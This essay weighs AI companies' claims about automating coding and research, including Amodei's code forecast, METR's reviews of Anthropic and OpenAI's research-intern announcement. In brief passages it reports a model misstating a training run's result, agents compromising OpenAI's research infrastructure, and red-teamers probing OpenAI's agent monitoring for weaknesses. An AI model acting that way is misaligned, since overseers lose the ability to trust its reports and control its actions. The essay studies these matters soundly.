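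Others read the forecast differently. The Information asked Claude to grade it as a claim about all code, and Claude gave it an F. In an online discussion headed *Dario Amodei*, one scorer called the forecast false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Someone replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of an amount of code. The reply is fairer, because Amodei forecast an amount of code, not a gain in productivity.

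| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes, for a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly |
| Merged code across Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Production code everywhere | 20–25%, by Claude's estimate | No |

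Greenblatt had predicted that the forecast would fail, so he wasn't a neutral judge, and he relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. But his 50% estimate fits the figures Anthropic published later. If Claude's share of merged code rose steadily from about 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026, it would have been about 44% in October 2025.

Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. He read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of failure. If Greenblatt had put the chance of failure at 80%, the miss would be about 2.3 times as probable on his view as on Amodei's, and a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Greenblatt by 2.3 to 1. That is about 1.2 bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Greenblatt's own estimate was "a little over 1 bit", which is a modest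 penalty and doesn't show that Amodei is an unreliable forecaster.

### How Anthropic responded

In September 2025, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He suggested that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at the company, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. News articles mostly reported the first answer.

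In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that the share of lines was a very weak criterion anyway. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it had been about eleven. This error made the forecast look less overdue because it implied a deadline two or three months later than the real one.

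Amodei had a point about the layoffs, because he had never predicted them. But that doesn't help with the lines of code, because 70% is far from 90%. Greenblatt was bothered more by the lack of a clear correction than by the miss. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even about simple facts, unless something more official backs them up. He does believe specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more people check those before publication.

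Amodei's forecast looks better with more time. Anthropic gave its share as 70–90% in January 2026, over 80% of merged code in May, and over 90% of "contributions" in September. Depending on the definition, Anthropic therefore reached 90% between 10 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, or two to four times the 4.5-month midpoint of his range. Greenblatt had expected 9 to 15 months.

Amodei correctly predicted a huge change but got the date wrong. Shortly before he spoke, Claude's share of merged code was still in the low single digits. A sceptic who expected it to stay below 10% for a year would have been much further off than he was.

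The second half of the forecast, about essentially all code, is nearly impossible to score because of the word "may". At the same event, Amodei made a forecast that is easier to score, saying he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. That window opens in March 2027.

Another of his forecasts can be checked sooner. At Davos in January 2026, he suggested that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish (Fortune, 2026). In the Patel interview he described a sequence in which AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90% of the engineer's whole job (which includes setting up computers, testing features and writing memos), then all of today's tasks. In this sequence, demand for engineers falls by 90% only after the last of these stages.

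The Davos forecast concerns the third or fourth of these stages, so another announcement about lines of code won't show whether it was right. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. That figure covers more than software engineering, but it makes 90% of the whole job by January look unlikely.

### Zuckerberg's AI engineers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a vaguer forecast in January 2025. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said he expected 2025 to be the year when "it becomes possible to build" an AI agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer. But according to Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2024 Q4*, he then said in answer to a question that he didn't expect an AI engineer to be in extremely wide use that year.

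This forecast is hard to prove wrong, because an agent can be possible to build without anyone building it, and there is no agreed test for what counts as a mid-level engineer. The best agents of late 2025 arguably qualified if an agent only has to write code to a clear specification, but almost certainly didn't if it has to do the whole job. Several months after the deadline, only one of 18 Anthropic employees thought that the much stronger Mythos Preview could replace even an entry-level researcher or engineer.

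On the same call, Zuckerberg said he expected an AI assistant, probably Meta's, to reach more than a billion people in 2025. Meta's assistant had over 700 million monthly users at the time, and that May the company announced that it had reached a billion. This was a safer forecast, because Meta could add users by putting the assistant in front of people who already used its apps.

In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told Patel that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on AI agents. He said he didn't mean autocomplete. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* quotes him as saying that the AI would take a goal, run tests, find problems, and write better code than "the average very good person on the team". The deadline passed in October 2026. His prediction about the share of code is plausible, since AI was writing more than half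 of the code at both Google and Anthropic by then. Checking his prediction about quality would require a blind comparison of the AI's code with that of Meta's engineers.

In July 2026, Zuckerberg told employees that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Paul and Rozen reported this from a recording, in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. In May, Meta had laid off about 10% of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams, partly to take advantage of AI-assisted work. He conceded that these changes hadn't yet produced the hoped-for benefits.

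The layoffs suggest that the earlier optimism was sincere, because few companies would reorganise on that scale for a story they didn't believe. The admission is also fairly credible, since he made it to his own staff and it reflected badly on him. But it is weaker evidence about AI agents in general, because a company that has just moved thousands of people into new jobs may take a while to benefit from any tool. Anthropic's merged code per engineer also kept rising over roughly the same months, and "hasn't accelerated" doesn't mean agents stopped improving.

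Zuckerberg expected Meta to see more significant benefits within another three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027. He didn't say how to measure them.

### Discoveries that got smaller

Unlike a forecast, a claim that AI has just made a discovery can already be wrong when someone makes it. For example, Anthropic's staff initially reported that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, but when the company followed up, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported.

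Anthropic explains that in some of those cases the model had only carried out a person's idea. In others, it became less clear who deserved the credit after the company reconstructed the full order of events.

The model's own reports may also have misled people, although Anthropic doesn't list this as a cause. In one example from the system card, Mythos Preview told a user that a training run had finished and reached 100% of its target. When the user doubted this, the model looked again and found that it had read the target instead of the progress towards it. An employee who accepted the first answer would have passed on the mistake.

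Some shrinking was to be expected because Anthropic mostly followed up on positive claims, a selection bias it acknowledges. Suppose the model makes 20 contributions of equal size, and people at first overrate ten of them and underrate the other ten. If they announce and follow up on only the ten that look big, all ten will turn out smaller than announced, even though first impressions were right on average.

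The claims shrank, which is a good reason to discount any single early report but doesn't show that staff overrate the model overall. The shrinking also suited Anthropic, which used it to argue that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research. The company says only that there were "several" claims, and doesn't say what they were about.

Public claims of discovery have run into similar problems. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. These are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, many of them open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open when he simply didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers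 that he had missed.

Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature, but argued that this was still valuable because such searches are hard. He was right, but finding a forgotten proof is much weaker evidence of automated research than finding a new one.

The same kind of claim held up better a few months later. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said AI had solved another Erdős problem, number 728, more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. As with Amodei's 90% figure, OpenAI's staff had described something AI couldn't yet do but would do fairly soon.

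The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme claim is about credit. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

Both accounts could be true, because "helped to discover" doesn't rule out other people's work. But the group's account greatly affects what the claim shows about AI, because if Claude started from four years of unpublished results, it may have contributed only the last step. The most useful evidence would be a record of what the researchers gave Claude and what it then produced, like the timelines that changed Anthropic's view of its employees' claims.

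### Claims that were sound or too cautious

Some claims that sounded like hype have mostly held up when checked. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in finding security flaws and in developing exploits, which use such flaws to attack systems. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and hadn't caused a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Part of the disagreement about how the two models compared came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests that people first used to compare the models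 were also too easy to show a difference between them.

Anthropic published some of the scores, but others came from outside organizations such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Even the lower end of the interval is well above zero, so the claim about exploits looks sound.

The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. The number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organizations was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

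Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. The newer model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. So outsiders could largely confirm one claim in Anthropic's announcement, but they couldn't separate another from the effect of the money spent.

People outside the companies have often made the opposite error and underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how soon AI would pass various tests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other standard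 benchmarks.

A reader who automatically discounts AI companies' predictions risks making the same error. In the February interview, Patel credited Amodei with correctly forecasting, three years earlier, AI that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. But Patel was unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such an AI could automate large parts of office work. The forecast came true without that automation, much as 90% of the code didn't turn out to mean 90% of the work.

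Companies' statements can also be too cautious. Anthropic admitted that it was slow to notice its own acceleration, so its reassurances on that subject were out of date for at least a while.

### Which kinds of statement did better

| Kind of statement | Examples | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of how much work AI will do | Amodei's 90%, Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer | Right direction, but late or too vague to score |
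| First reports of a discovery | Mythos Preview's contributions, Erdős problems, the enzyme system | Smaller, not new, or in dispute over credit |
| Claims about a specific ability | Mythos Preview on exploits and on finding flaws | One sound, one unresolved |
| Reassurances about the pace of research | Anthropic before its amended filing | Too cautious at least once |

The sample is only about a dozen statements from three companies, and it isn't random. Critics check bold claims and ignore dull ones, so a list of well-known cases will make companies look less reliable than they are. Even the most consistent row is weak evidence, because if half of all first reports of AI discoveries were accurate, three unrelated ones would still all be inaccurate one time in eight.

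Whether a statement held up may also depend less on its subject than on how carefully someone checked it first. Amodei gave his forecast in a spoken answer at a public event, and Weil made his claim in a social media post. The claims about exploits came with a long technical document and tests that others could repeat. This supports Greenblatt's advice to trust specific claims in formal documents more than remarks. Anthropic's late discovery of its own acceleration is a partial exception, because the reassurances had appeared in its system cards, which are formal documents.

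Until there are more cases, a reader can make some rough adjustments. Amodei's 90% prediction took two to four times as long to come true as he forecast, so it's reasonable to expect similar predictions to come true late, though one case can't show how late. A reader also loses little by waiting a week or two before believing that AI has made a discovery, since Bloom soon corrected the Erdős claim. OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 is harder to judge, because the company set the deadline, wrote the definition and declared the goal met.

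## What outsiders can check

When a company both sets a goal and judges whether it has met it, readers need someone else to examine the evidence. The best-documented case is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research in any field.

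### A survey of 16 people

Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show what Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

The questionnaire, which Anthropic showed to METR, makes that sentence much less reassuring. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

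Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that Anthropic followed up selectively with the people whose answers implied more risk.

Correcting mistakes in only one direction can make a survey less accurate. Suppose 4 of the 16 respondents really think the model meets the threshold, but two of them misread the question and answer no, while two of the other 12 misread it and answer yes. The survey then gets four yes answers, which is the right number by luck. If the company questions only the people who answered yes, it will correct the two mistaken answers and report two, which is half the true number.

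One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Readers could not have found this out from the published report, and METR learned of it only in correspondence with the company.

METR had smaller complaints about the wording. The survey's title named the safety level that the company was trying to rule in or out, and one table included questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees who had barely used the model could judge how good it might become with better software.

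Because the survey was about replacing researchers, even a perfect version would have missed other ways AI could speed up research. Progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, even if no model could replace a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic couldn't have cited those months of use in February, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original evidence. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its survey was weak evidence for that conclusion.

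### The terms of access

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic checked the text for sensitive information before publication and removed nothing. It also had a general right to veto the review, which METR hopes to exclude from future agreements.

The veto did less damage than it might have, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if the review had never appeared. The published review was also critical, so Anthropic didn't use the veto to suppress criticism. Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill may also soften a sentence before the company sees it, which is harder to detect.

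The review was also slow. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and published on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. But the process led to corrections. METR published a second version that left out the complaint about the missing answer, because it expected Anthropic to fix its wording. METR recommends that readers use the original version, which assesses what Anthropic first wrote.

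Outside reviewers can get better terms than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk of AI agents acting against the companies that use them. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

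### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the risk report, but had not done so when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR examined the claim about research speed at Anthropic's invitation.

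That investigation produced the estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders couldn't have made the first estimate as well, because the data included several unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who sees only public models can still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the higher estimate.

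The 80% is harder to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, according to the podcast host Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR describes the redaction terms in a text that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redactions and could freely publish its overall conclusions on risk. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

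McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction was necessary. The rate of improvement, which comes from test scores, therefore deserves more weight than the share of it due to AI.

Even the test scores have weaknesses. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani list some of METR's caveats. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

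Even when outsiders have good access, employees' estimates of their own productivity are still opinions rather than measurements, with all the usual problems. METR had access to informal polls in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR is independent of AI companies, but not completely. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for these assessments, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that AI companies give it free use of their models. It also needs companies to keep inviting it. However, thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably didn't steer the investigation towards one.

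### Giving AI a research question

Outsiders can test a model that is on sale without being invited to. Anthropic's weak-supervision study showed that agents can improve a numerical score, but much research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore gave agents the main question of an unpublished research paper and asked that paper's authors to grade the result. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

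They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model changes in character. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use, chips for experiments and full internet access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

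The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty chip setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one known bug in the agent software, and they extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The engineering went better than the team had predicted. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

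The research was poor. The authors gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the other question tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

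Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, both papers would still be rejected 25% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, both would be rejected 81% of the time, so the result favours the lower rate by only about 3 to 1. The logs provide further evidence because they show the same mistakes in both runs. When the team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, the model had similar problems, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

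The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews, along with the full logs for one of the two papers. They didn't compare the agents with a person who had only six days, so the study doesn't show that a researcher would have done better in that time. But the graders objected mainly to the agents' choices, which more time probably wouldn't have fixed.

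*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that tests of whole projects are a poor guide to how fast a company is moving, because it can speed up its research by handing parts of it to AI. That is mostly right, although "nothing" is too strong. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while people remained in control of the research, so agents can fail at whole projects and still make their users much faster. But agents' failures on whole projects are evidence against any claim that models of this generation can do open-ended research alone. They also fit Anthropic's finding that no work was at level 5.

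Neither model is still the strongest available, and the public may not get access to the full abilities of newer ones. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's best model because the company had limited what Claude Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research. Anthropic's staff may not have this limit, in which case outside tests will understate what the staff can do with AI.

Claims about AI's role inside a company can't be tested this way. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page system card.

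### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues wrote a list of 14 better indicators, mainly for companies and governments. Toner and colleagues collected their own list of 14 at the Georgetown workshop. The table combines the main indicators from both lists, and its last column gives plausible ways to distort each one.

| Indicator | What it would reveal | Who has the data | How a company could distort it |
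|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI is able to do the work | Anyone who can use the model | Train on similar tasks, or publish only good scores |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Whether research is advancing faster | The company, though outsiders can estimate it | Choose a score that suits its latest methods |
| How researchers spend their hours | Which work people still do | The company | Record time spent supervising agents as research |
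| How the company divides its computing power | How much goes to running AI on research | The company, though outsiders can estimate it | Move work from one category to another |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | The company | Move costs between budgets |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company still needs as many people | The company, and partly public sources | Use contractors or change job titles |
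| What AI may do without approval | How far the company trusts it | The company | Grant permissions that staff rarely use |
| Share of AI's work with defects | Whether human checking keeps up | The company | Look less carefully for defects |
| Delay between internal use and release | How far staff are ahead of the public | The company | Release a weaker version early |

Test scores are the easiest evidence for outsiders to get, and they can reveal an ability before companies use it widely. But in January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for proposing research ideas or setting a research strategy. A test of strategy would be especially useful, because the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues started with reasonable ideas but didn't rethink their approach when those ideas failed. Automatic grading can also overstate what AI can do. METR's *June August 2025 progress report*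 (2025) describes an agent whose code for real software tasks often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review. Agents have improved a lot since then, but there is still a difference between passing a test and satisfying an expert.

Toner and colleagues think it is feasible and especially valuable to measure research progress, for example by the computing power needed to reach a fixed result. Such measurements track the pace of progress directly but don't identify its cause, since a company could also speed up by hiring better researchers.

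Among measures of the extent of automation, Chan and colleagues consider the number of researchers, the division of computing power and the share of spending on computing relatively easy for companies to track. The division of computing power would be particularly useful to know, because Cunningham and colleagues' test of the feedback loop depends on how much a company spends on running AI.

Each of these can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. If a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers, computing makes up 75% of the total. If the price of chips then rises by half, the share becomes 82%, even though AI does the same work as before.

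If AI has taken over most experiments at a company, the company should be using more of its computing power to run agents, its researchers should be spending fewer hours on experiments, and it should need less computing power each year to reach the same score. These three indicators together are harder to explain away than any one alone, and much harder to manipulate.

Secrecy is the main practical obstacle to outside checks. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report some figures confidentially to governments, which might publish industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets and help officials see a trend, but it wouldn't help a reader check one company's announcement, because a total doesn't show what each company contributed.

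### Promises and legal duties

In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and ANI reported that month that Altman had pledged to match this at OpenAI. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic don't fulfil Anthropic's commitment. McCandlish says that work is separate and began well before the commitment, although he cites it as an example of why evaluators are a good idea.

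The value of the promise will depend on its terms. An evaluator who sees everything but needs permission to publish may improve the company's decisions without telling the public anything. METR has proposed regular assessments of how much AI is accelerating research, the risk of agents misbehaving, and the company's ability to catch them.

According to METR's list of updates, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. They had substantial access, but they tested OpenAI's monitoring, not the speed of its research. As of November 5, the list included reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research but none of OpenAI's.

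OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track progress toward recursive self-improvement. Existing laws address related risks but don't require this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send state officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Those summaries could cover risks from automated research, but they aren't public. Companies that sign a European Union code of practice report on the risks of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. Toner and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026.

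A stricter law could have drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally, and Toner and colleagues worry that a legal duty would give lawyers more say over what companies share. The law might also keep today's indicators in place after they had stopped being useful. Protecting whistleblowers avoids some of these problems. Most older protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but a company that automates its research dangerously fast may not be breaking any law. SB 53 includes protections designed for employees of frontier AI companies.

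### What is hardest to fake

Evidence is hard to fake if the company doesn't control it, or if a false version would contradict other records. This is different from being relevant. The first kind of evidence below is the hardest to fake but concerns what AI can do, while the second is the best available on the pace of progress. From hardest to easiest to fake, the main kinds are:

1. Outsiders' tests of released models on unpublished problems. The company chooses neither the problems nor the graders. It can weaken the model before release, but that would hide an ability, not invent one.
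2. Investigations by outsiders who see internal records, interview staff and can publish their conclusions freely. To mislead them, a company would have to make test scores, training data and many employees' accounts agree. It can still withhold records and redact the evidence.
3. Audited figures for spending. Suppliers have matching invoices, and investors can sue over false accounts. Ordinary accounts don't show how much computing power goes to AI that does research, however.
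4. Outside reviews of the company's own argument, such as METR's in May. The reviewer can find a miscounted answer, but mostly works with evidence that the company collected and chose to share.
5. Figures that a company publishes regularly under a fixed definition. It can choose a flattering definition at the start, but a later change of method would be visible. Anthropic's automation index could become evidence of this kind if the company keeps the method the same.
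6. Single figures from company records, such as a share of code. The records could disprove an invented figure, but not a generous definition.
7. Staff estimates. No record can contradict them, and people can be sincerely wrong, like the developers in METR's trial. The company also decides whom to ask and whose answers to question.
8. Selected successes and vague declarations. The company can leave out its failures, or choose words that nobody could check.

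## A worked reading of OpenAI's "research intern" announcement

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. Such claims are hard to check, but OpenAI published this one with many figures from its own records, some of which make the intern look less capable than its name suggests. With these figures, a reader can apply the usual checks in order, starting with what OpenAI counted.

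### The goal and its definition

In October 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was aiming for an automated research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely at this. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review described the planned intern as a system that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself.

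In September, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. "Under human direction" replaced the earlier phrase "by itself". The two descriptions are consistent if a person sets the task and the agent does the rest, but not if a person has to step in halfway through, which OpenAI's own figures show was common on longer tasks.

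The definition also sets no minimum success rate. "Can" could describe a system that finishes one such task in five or one that finishes nineteen in twenty. OpenAI writes that it met the goal "according to our measurements", but the announcement gives no success rate for tasks of a few days. The longest tasks it gives a figure for would take a person four to eight hours.

The word "intern" suggests a comparison with people that isn't in the definition. A human research intern usually spends months on one project and learns along the way. In July, The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. That is a stronger claim than the September definition, although the remaining tasks could matter most.

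OpenAI's earlier descriptions of the research intern were too vague to show whether it later lowered its standard. That vagueness gave OpenAI a lot of freedom to declare success.

### What the figures count

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work and warns that the ratio doesn't measure productivity. If a researcher sets three agents to fix the same bug and throws away two of the fixes, all three agents' running time still counts.

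Other journalists treated the agents' running time as output. Kahn opened his article by saying that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day people work. Spider's Web's Polish headline, *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026), means that the intern does three days' work in eight hours. The 3.1 agent-workdays would add 31% to what the staff produce if an hour of agent time were worth six minutes of a researcher's time, and 155% if it were worth thirty minutes. OpenAI published nothing that would help a reader choose between these figures.

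The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the list prices OpenAI charges outside developers, so the company's own costs are presumably lower. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The gap between $600 and $7,000 also shows that a few people account for much of the use. If nine out of ten researchers used $600 a day and the tenth used $7,000, the tenth would account for 56% of the total. The 3.1 agent-workdays are a total for the whole organization, so the typical researcher probably ran far fewer.

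Spending can rise because the model costs more per token. In his note on the OpenAI post, Willison describes a chart showing median daily spending rising from about $150 in July to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost twice as much per token, a fourfold rise in spending would mean only a twofold rise in tokens used.

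The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output" for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. "Output" presumably means text from agents, not research. Growth from $5 to $620 a day would be 124-fold, and OpenAI says the median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown significantly. With twice as many chips, staff could run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI.

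August was also an unusual month for experiments. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. From then until August 6, most of the computing power for one type of experiment on its strongest models went to testing safety and security improvements. If the count includes these runs, they raise it without directly making models more capable.

The evidence from OpenAI's support channels is less dramatic but more convincing. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them, though Kahn reports that several did. Nobody had an obvious reason to exaggerate these declines, and they reflect a problem that used to take up people's time. OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over the questions,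 but some of the decline could come from better infrastructure or from people asking colleagues privately.

The time saved may still be small. If a researcher used to lose two hours of a 40-hour week waiting for answers, and agents now answer at once, she works about 1.05 times as fast.

### Success, as judged by AI

OpenAI's most relevant figures are the success rates, because they show whether agents finish the work. These rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. According to a discussion of OpenAI's post on the forum LessWrong, they come from a random sample of 2% of conversations from those seven months. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded.

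OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain, which limits how far readers can generalise from the charts, as The Rundown AI points out. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are unclear. The published success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. People may also drop a conversation when an agent is getting nowhere, which would make failures more likely than successes to be counted as unclear.

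A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. An intervention could be a short answer to a question or a correction that saved the agent from failing, and the figure doesn't separate the two. It is also an average over six months in which the models improved, so it may understate what agents could do by the end. The success data stop in July, and OpenAI declared the goal met in September, so the published data wouldn't cover a much better model that staff had started using in between.

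In Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents wrote. Together with the interventions, this fits OpenAI's own description of a system that works under direction better than the idea of an agent that solves a research problem on its own.

### From the figures to a speed-up

None of the September figures is a staff speed-up, and OpenAI doesn't offer one. It says only that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

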